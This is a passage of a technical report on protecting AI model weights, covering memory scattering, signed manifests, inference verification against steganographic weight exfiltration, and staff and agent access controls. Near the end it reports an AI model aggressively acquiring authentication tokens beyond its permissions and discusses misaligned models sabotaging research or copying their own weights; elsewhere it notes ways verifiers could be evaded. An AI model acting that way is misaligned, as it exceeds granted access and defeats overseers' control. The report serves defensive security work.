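CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues proposed in 2026, is designed to defend against attackers who can copy a GPU's raw memory or record its traffic but cannot control the serving software. Other researchers had already demonstrated both methods. In an attack called TunnelS, a modified driver on another machine copied GPU memory over idle connections. In another attack, Hermes, a device on the link between CPU and GPU captured enough traffic to reconstruct a model.

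Both attacks are easier because serving programs normally put weights in large, continuous blocks and load the layers in order. An attacker can use this layout to work out where each layer starts and how the parts fit together. CloakLM disrupts this pattern in three ways.

- It sends harmless data over the link to the GPU, which leaves less idle capacity for a thief and adds noise to recordings.
- It loads the model's layers in random order.
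- It scatters the weights across the GPU's memory in 2 MB pages and can rearrange those pages while the model runs.

The serving program keeps a map of the pages, so the model produces the same answers. The weights themselves remain in plaintext.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs with Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 30 billion weights. They reconstructed up to 11 GB of a model from copied memory in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reconstruct even 64 MB in the same time with it. The extra traffic also increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

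Scattering the pages a single time took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and did not measurably slow the model afterwards. Performance also held steady when the software rearranged the pages every 1,500 passes. The extra traffic had a larger effect on loading, adding about 9 seconds for the 8-billion-weight model and 36 seconds for the 30-billion-weight one. At the same rate, a trillion-weight model would take about 19 minutes longer to load over a single link, though several GPUs loading in parallel would reduce the delay.

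These results show only that CloakLM defeats the reconstruction methods Jain and colleagues tried. Their main method tested different orders of memory blocks until the model gave a known correct answer. A more capable attacker might identify pages from patterns in the numbers, or solve one layer at a time. An attacker could also keep the copied pages and work on them for years. The evidence that CloakLM protects against recording is weaker, because Jain and colleagues simulated the recording device and tested it on a small image-style network that sorts inputs into two classes.

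CloakLM does not protect against an attacker who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, since that attacker can read the page map. A TEE is meant to stop those attackers, so a developer could combine the two, using the TEE to block access and CloakLM to make any memory that still leaks harder to use. NVIDIA does not list the L40S's GPU generation as supporting confidential computing, so the combination still needs testing. CloakLM's extra traffic could be a problem when used with a TEE, because it would compete for the roughly 10 gigabytes per second that each GPU's encrypted link can carry.

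## Checking that every machine serves the right weights

The protections described so far are meant to stop people from reading the weights. A developer also has to make sure every host runs the intended weights correctly. In a fleet of thousands of hosts using several kinds of chip, this can go wrong even without an attack.

### Four kinds of fault

An intruder could alter a weight file, for example to make the model write insecure code for one customer. A host that was offline during an update could load a genuine but outdated version. A hardware error could change weights in memory after they loaded correctly. Faulty software could produce bad answers even from correct weights. A check that catches one of these problems may miss the others.

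| Fault | Check that can find it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Altered files | Hashes in a signed list | Changes made before signing |
| Wrong or outdated version | Comparison with a record of current releases | Errors in the record |
| Corruption in memory | Error-correcting memory, repeated checksums | Rare errors in several bits at once; false reports from a compromised host |
| Faulty software | Tests of the model's answers | Rare faults; faults that the reference machine shares |

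### Hashing a terabyte

A host checks a file by computing its hash and comparing the result with the value the developer recorded. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its SHA-256 hash.

At an illustrative speed of 2 GB per second, one processor core takes about 500 seconds to hash a 1 TB file. More cores don't help with a single file, because each step of SHA-256 uses the previous step's result. If the developer splits the weights into 32 equal pieces with a hash for each, 32 cores can finish in about 16 seconds, provided they receive 64 GB of data per second. A host that downloads weights over a 100 Gbit/s link gets only 12.5 GB per second. Seven cores could hash the data as it arrives, so the check would add almost nothing to the 80-second download.

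A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, combines the hashes of many chunks into one. The software hashes each chunk, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until a single root hash remains. Changing any chunk changes the root. With 4,000 chunks of 250 MB, the tree has 12 levels above the chunk hashes, so a host that knows the root can check any one chunk with at most 12 other hashes, or 384 bytes. A host downloading from peers can therefore reject a bad chunk at once and fetch another copy, instead of finding the problem after receiving the whole terabyte.

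Encrypted files can include a similar check. In CryptoTensors, Zhu and colleagues store an authentication tag for each encrypted tensor, and decryption fails if anyone has changed the ciphertext. Someone with the data key could compute a valid tag for altered weights, but the signed header contains the tags, so the signature would no longer match. Developers can also leave some tensors unencrypted, and those have no tag.

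Weights loaded by the fastest methods are harder to check. FlashBoot copies a 217 GB part of a model between GPUs in about 0.3 seconds, while 32 CPU cores would need 3.4 seconds to hash it. The data also never passes through the CPU. An operator would have to hash the weights on the GPU, or start serving and check them afterwards.

### Signed manifests

A host needs a trustworthy source for the expected hashes. An intruder who can replace weights in a storage service may also be able to replace a list of hashes stored with them. The developer can guard against this by signing the list with a private key. Hosts check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures.

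The main public standard for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file in a model's package with its hash. Besides the weights, the package can include configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Including them is useful because a change to either can ruin the answers of an unaltered model. One signature covers the whole manifest, so an intruder cannot swap in a single file from another version. The signature is detached, meaning it sits in a separate file and the model's own files don't change. That file also contains the manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, so the two cannot become separated.

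A valid signature is only useful if the host also checks who made it. IBM signs its openly available Granite models, and the command in IBM's *Signature verification* specifies the IBM identity that must have signed them. Without that check, a host could accept weights that a stranger had altered and signed. The host should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list, since serving software might load them automatically. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies the same format to add-ons for AI agents, describes an option to ignore unsigned files but recommends strict checking for production releases.

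Developers can sign with their own keys, and *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software library for OMS, supports hardware devices that hold those keys. Developers can also use Sigstore, an open-source service that removes the need to protect a long-lived key. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. A transparency log then records the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the model-signing software, which includes this method.

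A transparency log is a hash tree that only grows. Anyone with access can confirm that it contains an entry and that nobody has changed or removed earlier ones. If an intruder took over a developer's account and signed altered weights, the signature would appear in the log. The log would not block the weights, so the developer would have to watch for entries it did not make. A developer that keeps its weights private may not want a public record of each new model it prepares. OMS therefore supports private Sigstore instances, but an intruder who controlled one could rewrite its log undetected unless someone outside kept copies of the root hash.

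NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle are adopting OMS, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification. NGC and Kaggle distribute models to the public, but a developer could use the same format inside a private fleet.

### What a signature cannot show

A signature shows that the files have not changed since the developer signed them. If an intruder alters the weights during training or conversion, the developer may sign the altered version. Signing each version as soon as it is finished gives an intruder less time to alter it beforehand.

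Outdated versions keep their valid signatures, so a host has to compare its manifest with a current record of which version it should be running. The developer should sign that record too and give it an expiry date. Otherwise an intruder could keep showing the host an old record that names a model with a known weakness.

Each converted version of a model needs its own manifest. Quantizing a model from two bytes per weight to one changes nearly every byte, so comparing the new file's hash with the original's cannot distinguish a legitimate conversion from tampering. The developer can record the hashes of the original weights and the conversion software, then have a second machine repeat the conversion and compare the resulting files, as with a reproducible build. If the conversion isn't reproducible, the developer has to compare the models' behavior.

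### From the file to accelerator memory

A matching file hash doesn't show that the accelerators hold the right weights. The loading software may split the weights, rearrange them or convert them to another number format, so even a correct copy in memory may not match the file byte for byte. The copy in memory can also change after loading.

An operator can load the model on a trusted machine and record a checksum (a short value computed from the data) for each accelerator's part of the weights. Every host then computes the same checksums after loading the model, and again while it runs, to compare with the recorded values. If a 1 TB model is spread over 16 H100s, each holds 62.5 GB. An H100 can read its memory at about 3 TB per second, so reading every weight takes about 0.02 seconds. A cryptographic hash takes longer to compute than a simpler checksum. The simpler checksum is enough for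 accidental errors, but an intruder could design a change to the weights that leaves it the same. An intruder who controls the host could also report the expected value without checking anything, so the checksum program should run inside attested software.

A single wrong bit can matter a lot. In bf16, a common two-byte number format, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, which will rarely affect an answer. But flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin every calculation that uses it.

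Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with the data to catch such errors. The usual type repairs one wrong bit in a small block and detects two, but three or more can escape detection or cause a false repair. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on workstation GPUs with GDDR6, a common graphics-card memory, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%.

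Attackers can also cause bit errors deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that this attack, long known to work on ordinary computer memory, also works on a GPU. The researchers caused eight bit flips in an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and used such flips to reduce the accuracy of machine learning models. They found no flips in an A100, a data center GPU with HBM memory, or in a laptop GPU.

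NVIDIA advised turning on ECC, but *GPUThor* showed that this is not always enough. Lin and colleagues caused errors on an A6000 that ECC could not correct, and used them to take control of the computer. NVIDIA issued a new security notice on August 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

These results don't show an immediate danger to most frontier models. Data center accelerators such as the H100 use HBM, and Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the HBM cards they tested. The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU, which a user who only sends text normally can't do. A developer can reduce the risk further by not sharing GPUs with other customers. Operators should watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which may indicate an attack or failing hardware.

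### Anthropic's three bugs

The routing error and the wrong TPU setting at Anthropic, mentioned in the first section, were two of three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's postmortem describes in unusual detail how machines in its fleet came to behave differently from one another without an attacker.

On August 5, the routing error began sending some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). At first, it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which peaked two days later. The router tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's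 programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected never exceeded 0.18%.

Anthropic deployed the faulty TPU setting on August 25. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed it on September 2.

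A compiler bug, also on TPUs, was the hardest to diagnose. To choose the next token, the software first found the most probable candidates using a fast approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. A December 2024 workaround for a different problem had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround in late August. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behavior changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

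Since none of these bugs involved the weights, file hashes and memory checksums would probably have matched on every host throughout the incident.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, lists it as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the routing error began. Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its quality tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

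Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and adding a check for unexpected characters before deployment. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

### Test prompts and statistical comparisons

The simplest test of behavior is to send the same prompts to every host and compare the answers with those from a trusted machine. Small numerical differences can change one token and therefore everything after it, so comparing the probabilities of the next token is more reliable than comparing whole answers. The developer should add new prompts regularly, because a compromised host could recognize the old ones and answer them correctly.

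Sending test prompts directly to each host can reveal one bad machine among thousands, but it might have missed Anthropic's routing error if each server worked as configured. Sending them through the public interface also tests the router. At an error rate of 0.8%, the developer would need about 570 prompts for a 99% chance that at least one reached the wrong kind of server, and would detect the error only if the answer was noticeably worse.

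Statistical tests compare many answers from two endpoints to judge whether both run the same model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe one by Gao, Liang and Guestrin that uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts with a function k that scores the similarity of two texts. For answers x and x′ from one endpoint and y and y′ from the other, the squared discrepancy is

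MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If the endpoints behave identically, answers from different endpoints are as similar on average as answers from the same one, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each endpoint but 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2. The tester can then shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a result that large.

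These tests need only the text of the answers, so customers can use them to check a cloud company's endpoint. But they compare overall behavior and cannot verify a particular answer. A host that alters one answer in a thousand will barely change the average.

### Recomputing individual answers

Several methods can check individual answers. Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a calculation without repeating it, give the strongest guarantee. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that these proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2, far too slow for a public service. Other methods save small samples of the model's intermediate results for a second machine to check. A dishonest host can defeat these by writing any text it likes and then running the model on that text to produce matching samples.

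Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, instead recompute the model's choice of each token. They designed their system to catch an intruder who controls a serving host and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers (steganography) for an accomplice to collect. The system has three steps.

1. The API server logs each prompt and answer, along with the versions of the model and software and the seed, a number that determines the software's random choices.
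2. A separate verification server selects logged answers at random and recomputes them with trusted copies of the model and software.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ too much from the recomputed ones.

The seed makes this possible. A model gives each possible next token a probability. Many serving programs then use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a separate random number, derived from the seed, to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the highest total. The same probabilities and seed always produce the same token. To hide data, the intruder has to choose some tokens that the seed would not have produced.

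### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines serving the right weights can still produce different tokens because computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each sum rounds down, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Accelerators add numbers in different orders depending on how many requests they process together, how they divide long prompts, and which earlier results they reuse. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also send a token to another block of weights.

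Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times to measure how much its output varied. At about 95% of the points in the texts, only one next token appeared. Nearly all the other points had two. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, 99.8% of points had only one next token. Most of the variation in the hosted model therefore probably came from its serving environment.

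An exact comparison would flag many honest answers, so the verifier estimates how likely each token was, given the seed and a small amount of numerical noise. It labels a token safe if the score is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it labels the token suspicious if the model ranked it among its top few candidates, and dangerous otherwise. The ranking helps because the score alone gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1% of honest tokens from one model.

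### The security game

An intruder can still hide data by choosing among tokens that the verifier accepts. To limit how much, Rinberg and colleagues use a security game, which is a standard way in cryptography to define an attack precisely.

1. The game picks a secret string of n random bits, which stands for the weights, and a random seed.
2. The intruder, who knows both, writes an answer of up to ℓ tokens.
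3. A warden, which stands for the verifier, checks the answer against the seed. If it flags the answer, the intruder loses.
4. The accomplice reads the answer and tries to reconstruct the secret. The intruder wins if every bit is right.

A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest answer with probability at most α and no intruder can win with probability more than ε above the 2⁻ⁿ chance of a blind guess. For an answer of ℓ tokens and a warden that allows τ bits of choice per token, Rinberg and colleagues prove that ε is at most (2^(ℓτ) − 1)/2ⁿ. An undetected answer can therefore convey at most about ℓτ bits. With 500 tokens and one bit per token, the chance of conveying 1,000 bits is below 2⁻⁴⁹⁹.

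This limit holds even if the accomplice knows the seed. A stricter limit applies if the accomplice doesn't know it and the intruder has little time to search for convenient answers. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens had more than one acceptable choice. If each of those tokens had exactly two, an answer could convey about 0.02 bits per token, and sending out a 1 TB model would take about 400 trillion tokens. Rinberg and colleagues call this a simplified picture because an intruder might find prompts that lead to many more choices.

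### Detection figures and cost

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier cut the information an intruder could hide to under 0.5% of what was possible without it. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends about 1 TB of text a day would take more than 200 days with the verifier, instead of about one.

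That estimate depends on the amount of traffic. At the same rate, a service that sent ten times as much text could lose the model in about 20 days. The models are also small by frontier standards, and the method worked slightly less well with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

The paper gives two false alarm rates, below 1% in its summary and 0.01% in its list of contributions, so the actual rate is uncertain. The rate applies to each token, not each answer. If answers are 1,000 tokens long, a 0.01% rate means an average of one false alarm in every ten answers, while a 1% rate means ten in every answer. The developer therefore has to combine the scores from many tokens before acting. It could group them by user, machine or period, but an intruder who guesses the grouping can spread the hidden data across several groups.

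Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all the tokens in one pass instead of one at a time. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently for short texts. Rechecking 1% of answers would then add roughly 0.2% to 1% to the computing time, depending on how much of the original work went into reading the prompt.

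If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of only 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of about 12,500 has the same chance of including at least 100, which gives the security team better evidence than a single odd answer.

### What the verifier has to trust

The guarantees depend on several conditions, and some would be hard to meet in a fleet with an intruder.

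- The verification server must be honest, and must not leak the weights itself. It needs very little outbound bandwidth, so the operator can restrict its connection far more than a serving host's.
- The logs must contain every answer exactly as it left the data center. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing the hashes of answers and models in hash trees, so that later changes are detectable.
- The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the verifier will check.
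- The intruder must not control the seed, because choosing a convenient seed is another way to send data. The developer would have to stop users from setting it.
- There must be no other way out, such as hiding data in the timing of the answers.

The verifier also has to imitate the serving software closely. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Rinberg and colleagues explain how to extend their method to speculative decoding but didn't test the extension. A fleet with three kinds of chip would probably also show more benign variation than their experiments, which all used vLLM.

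A verifier like this might have shortened Anthropic's incident. If it had rechecked 1% of a million Sonnet 4 requests in early August, about 80 of those 10,000 answers would have come from the wrong servers. The verifier could have caught them only by using the configuration each request should have received, because copying each server's configuration from the log would have reproduced the same answers. The stray Thai characters would have been easy to detect because a correctly configured model would almost never choose them. The compiler bug would have been visible only if the verifier used different software to select tokens, since a verifier with the same bug could have made the same mistakes.

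## Controlling which staff and software can reach the weights

Encryption and attestation keep the weights from outsiders and, with a TEE, from many administrators. They protect less against the people who write the serving software, install it and decide what it may read. Many of these people can reach the weights, and so can anyone who steals their credentials.

### The routes to a host's weights

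| Access path | Who usually holds it | How it leads to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Storage permissions | Release engineers, deployment software | Download the files and, if they are encrypted, ask the KMS for the key |
| Deployment pipeline | Engineers who change the serving software, build and release systems | Install a program that reads the weights and sends them out |
| Cluster administration | Engineers who keep the hosts running | Open a command line on a host or start another program there |
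| Service accounts | Programs on each host | Use the program's credentials to read from storage |
| Cloud control plane | Account administrators, the operator's staff | Grant themselves any of the permissions above |

A developer that uses three clouds has to manage access for staff and for service accounts, which are logins for programs, through three control planes, each with its own administrators and permission rules. A role that is harmless on one cloud may include the right to read storage on another. An employee who changes jobs may lose access on two clouds but keep it on the third.

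### Why the right to deploy is the right to read

The serving program has to read the weights, so the storage service and the KMS give it access. An engineer who can change that program can steal the weights without any access of their own. They can add a few lines that send each tensor to an outside server as the program loads it, then deploy the new version. The storage log will show only a serving host loading a model, as it does after every restart.

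Code added to steal the weights can be hard to spot. RAND warns that a function returning a single weight by its position is enough, because a thief can call it for every position. Configuration can be as dangerous as code, for example if a setting opens a debugging connection to the host. RAND therefore defines "sensitive interactions" to include direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration that affects the system's security.

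If the KMS releases keys only to attested software, the right to read the weights belongs to whoever can approve a new measurement.

A developer that counts only the people who can open the weight files will underestimate how many people can take the weights. Suppose 15 people can read the files, 60 others can deploy serving code without approval, and another 10 administer clusters or cloud accounts. Then 85 people can take the weights. At the illustrative 0.1% yearly risk per person used earlier, the chance of a theft is 8.2% a year, compared with 1.5% for the 15 file readers alone.

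### An identity for each program

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the company controls software on Borg, the system that assigns programs to its servers. Every program runs under a service identity. When a program starts, Borg gives it cryptographic credentials to prove its identity to storage and other services. Only the employees responsible for a service can deploy programs under its identity.

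With this arrangement, an intruder who gets onto the internal network, or takes over an unrelated program on the same host, can't read the weights just by being there. An intruder who takes over the serving program, as happened at NEAR AI, gets all the access that program's identity allows. Credentials can also leak. If 1,000 hosts share one long-lived credential, a thief who copies it from any of them can use it wherever it is valid. Short-lived credentials that each work from only one host limit the damage.

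Identities also make it possible to enforce least privilege, the practice of giving each person and program only the permissions their job requires. A router needs no access to weights. A loader needs to read one model version in its own region, but not to change or delete it. RAND asks for a small set of predefined roles at SL1 and frequent removal of unnecessary permissions at SL2.

Least privilege limits what a thief can do with most stolen accounts. However, some accounts in any fleet must read the complete weights, and least privilege does not protect against their misuse. It also fails if people with few permissions can grant themselves more, so the developer should first restrict who can change permissions.

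### Temporary permission and a second person

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons such as biological weapons. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

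Making access expire reduces the time in which a stolen account is useful. If 100 engineers have standing access, their accounts can open the weights for a total of 876,000 hours a year. If each engineer instead gets two hours of access 20 times a year, the total is 4,000 hours, or about 0.5% of that. But two hours is still enough to copy a 1 TB model about nine times over a 10-gigabit link.

Requiring a second person to approve access protects against a single thief or stolen account. Suppose 20 people can request or approve access, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of trying to steal the weights or having their account stolen. The chance that this happens to at least one of them in a year is about 2%, while the chance that it happens to at least two is about 0.02%, a hundred times lower.

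The real benefit is probably smaller. One attacker may infect several employees' laptops in the same way, and a busy colleague may approve a plausible request without checking it. The approver may also be unable to see what the engineer does once the permission takes effect. RAND notes that a recruiter can invent an identity and purpose to suit an employee's beliefs, so the employee may help without knowing whom they are helping.

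At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to code that handles the weights. This gives other staff time to notice a malicious change before an attacker with two stolen accounts can approve it. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least one of the two people to be a specially vetted custodian. They also suggest enforcing the two-person rule cryptographically, by splitting a secret so that neither person can act with only their own part.

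Anthropic's report defines a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, and it places the risk from such people outside the scope of ASL-3. The company therefore doesn't claim that ASL-3 would stop theft by an employee who uses the two-party system.

### Running only signed and reviewed code

Google's system is the most fully documented example of controlling code in a large fleet. It works as follows.

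1. At least one engineer other than the author reviews each code change, and the owners of the affected system must approve it.
2. An isolated build system compiles the program and signs a record of its source code, dependencies, build settings and hash.
3. The service's owners set a policy for what may run under its identity. By default, the code and its configuration must both come from the company's repository. Changing the policy also requires review.
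4. When someone asks Borg to start a program, Borg checks it against the policy. The program gets its credentials only if it passes, even if the person has permission to deploy it.
5. At least once a day, software checks running programs against the latest policy and notifies the owners of any violations.

Step 4 closes a gap left by ordinary deployment permissions. Google's *Deploy only what you trust*, which introduced a similar check for its cloud customers, points out that an insider could otherwise bypass testing and deploy untrusted code. With the check, neither an engineer nor a thief using a stolen deployment account can run a program built on their own laptop.

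The check can't tell whether the reviewer understood the code. Google also acknowledges that it often can't apply the same review to every change that outside developers make to open-source software. This gap is serious for inference because widely used serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang are open source. Engineers can override the check in an emergency, and Google uses other controls for some machine learning work where code changes too often for human review. A theft can take minutes, and the daily check may not run until hours later. Google requires these protections for services that can reach user data or other sensitive information, but its document does not mention model weights.

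Anthropic's 2025 measures similarly require engineers to cryptographically sign changes to the most sensitive code, assign critical parts to particular teams, and require additional reviews for some changes. Anthropic's build system checks signatures using SLSA, an open specification that includes key ideas from Google's system. A signature helps investigators by showing whose key approved a change, but it doesn't make the code safe.

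RAND's SL4 measures go further by allowing only applications that have passed a thorough security review to run on devices with access to the weights. RAND expects popular machine learning platforms to fail such a review because they depend on so much other software. A developer would need a very large effort to secure them or write its own. The draft SL5 standard also bans interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave, so engineers can't type and run new commands there.

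Even approved programs can leak weights if someone runs them in a harmful combination. For example, one program might copy a tensor into a shared area of memory, and another might send that area's contents to a log. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and report that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

### Central logs

Logs can reveal a theft and help investigators identify the account involved, though they can't block it. A thief who controls a host can alter its local logs, so hosts should send records to a central system immediately. At SL2, RAND asks for logs that nobody can edit. At SL4, it suggests sending them to a separate network over a one-way link that an intruder on the host could not reach back through.

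A theft is hard to notice among normal activity. If 500 hosts download the weights every day when they restart, one more download hardly stands out. At SL4, RAND wants the security team to match every communication to one of a few well-understood types and investigate any that don't fit. A honeypot can also help, such as a fake set of weights that no employee has a reason to open, so any access to it raises an alarm. Anthropic uses honeypots, although many of the experts RAND consulted considered them ineffective.

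Unauthorized access can go undetected for weeks. In 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider reported it in April. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the models but did not get the weights. If the flaw had exposed weight files, the contractors could have copied them long before Anthropic responded.

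### RAND's limits on access

| Level | Who may have access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | Multifactor login; a record of which account accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the whole development team concerned | Hardware security keys, with a new login after about a minute; weights only on servers |
| SL3 | At most 20 people who can copy weights, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 100 who can run code through a limited interface | No standing access; two approvals for sensitive code; security review before sensitive actions |
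| SL4 | SL3 limits, with a ban on all third-party access | A 24-hour wait for changes to weight-handling code; no person or pair can enter the protected area without further approval |
| SL5 | Authorized people, but never alone | A trusted colleague present; no way to recover lost keys |

The main change at SL3 is that even authorized people can't open the weight files, except on an isolated network. Outside that network, they work through an interface that makes copying the weights difficult. An interface for inference could accept only text and return only the model's answer.

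RAND's example limits on output for researchers who run their own code conflict when the model is 1 TB. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year, or 10 GB, but also suggests allowing up to 50 researchers 1 GB a month each. One researcher's quota would exceed the annual total, and 50 researchers working together could take the whole model in 20 months. RAND also warns that a thief might copy only four bits of each weight, which would halve that time if each weight takes one byte. A developer should set the total first and then divide it among the accounts.

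At SL3, making a full copy of the weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. An executive can't approve each replica individually when a fleet scales automatically. But RAND allows a set number of copies to be approved in advance, so the executive could approve a maximum of 1,200 and let the scheduler start and stop replicas within that limit.

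At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, which is harder for a global fleet to ensure. A developer on rented hosts can arguably meet this condition only if a TEE prevents the operator from accessing the weights. Anthropic instead requires partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, audit logs and approval for model deployments. These controls reduce the risk from the operator's staff, but the developer still relies on the operator to apply them.

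### Shipping one fix to three clouds

Suppose an engineer has to fix a fault that makes a model select the wrong tokens. The developer serves the model on three clouds, each with a different chip, and uses all the controls described above. The table lists each approval and the ways one person could still take the weights.

| Step | Approvals | What one person could still do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
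| Reproduce the fault on a test host | One colleague grants two hours' access | The engineer copies the weights during that time | An interface that limits output |
| Submit the fix | One owner of the serving software | The engineer hides a leak that the reviewer misses | More reviewers and a 24-hour wait |
| Build a version for each chip | None; the build system signs all three | A build administrator adds a leak to every version | Independent builds that others compare |
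| Let the new versions obtain keys | One second administrator per cloud, three in all | A key administrator with a way around the rule approves their own program | No override that one person can use |
| Install the fix on a few hosts | One release manager per cloud, three in all | A cluster administrator reads a host's memory | A TEE and no command-line access |
| Install it on the other hosts | The same three release managers approve again | An account administrator grants themselves access to storage and keys | Two people for every change to permissions |
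| Remove the old version and temporary access | None; software does this automatically | Someone restarts a forgotten old version and exploits a known flaw | Removal of its measurement from all three key policies |

The engineer needs eleven approvals, but these mainly protect the normal release process. A cluster or account administrator can bypass that process, and each cloud has its own administrators. The cloud companies' staff may have similar powers outside the developer's approval system. The approvals also add less protection if one colleague can give several of them, so the developer could require different people to review the code and approve its access to keys.

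A serious fault may not leave time for all these steps, so operators keep emergency ways to bypass them, and each of these needs its own protection.

### AI agents with access

An AI agent that writes or deploys serving code has the same power over the weights as an engineer who does that work. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised models as a separate insider threat because they might sabotage research or copy their own weights to outside systems. The draft standard has no measures specific to this threat yet, though many of its defenses against state attackers would also help.

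Anthropic has already seen an agent go beyond its permissions. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 during the company's internal pilot use. An agent that collects these credentials can gain access that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic judged the model's overall risk to be very low but not negligible.

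An agent should have its own identity instead of borrowing an engineer's login. The developer can then give it fewer permissions and distinguish its actions in the logs. Its permissions should also expire sooner, because an agent can do in seconds what takes a person an hour.

Two-person approval needs more care when AI models write or review code. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, the approval is not an independent check, because both copies could share the same flaw or be misled by the same malicious instruction hidden in a file. At least one human should approve any change to code that can read the weights.

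People may struggle to keep up with that work. Ten reviewers who each spend five hours a day on review have an hour for each of 50 daily changes, but only six minutes for each if agents raise the number to 500. A developer could reserve human review for the small amount of code that handles weights, which is another reason to keep the loader small.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers monitoring of proposed code changes and automatic monitoring of staff use of Claude Code. The August edition discusses a gap in that coverage. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among its topics an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes changes across the report, including in its appendix on weight security, mainly to concern about models' hacking abilities.

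The draft SL5 standard keeps agents away from the weights as far as possible. Agents run their experiments on confined machines outside the Weight Enclaves, and their code can enter an enclave only after testing and signing. A serving fleet could similarly give agents a test model with the same structure but random weights, which they could use to find many faults in loading, speed and memory use. For a fault that appears only with the real weights, an engineer could run the agent's test through a limited interface and return only the results.

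## Access for operations staff working around the clock

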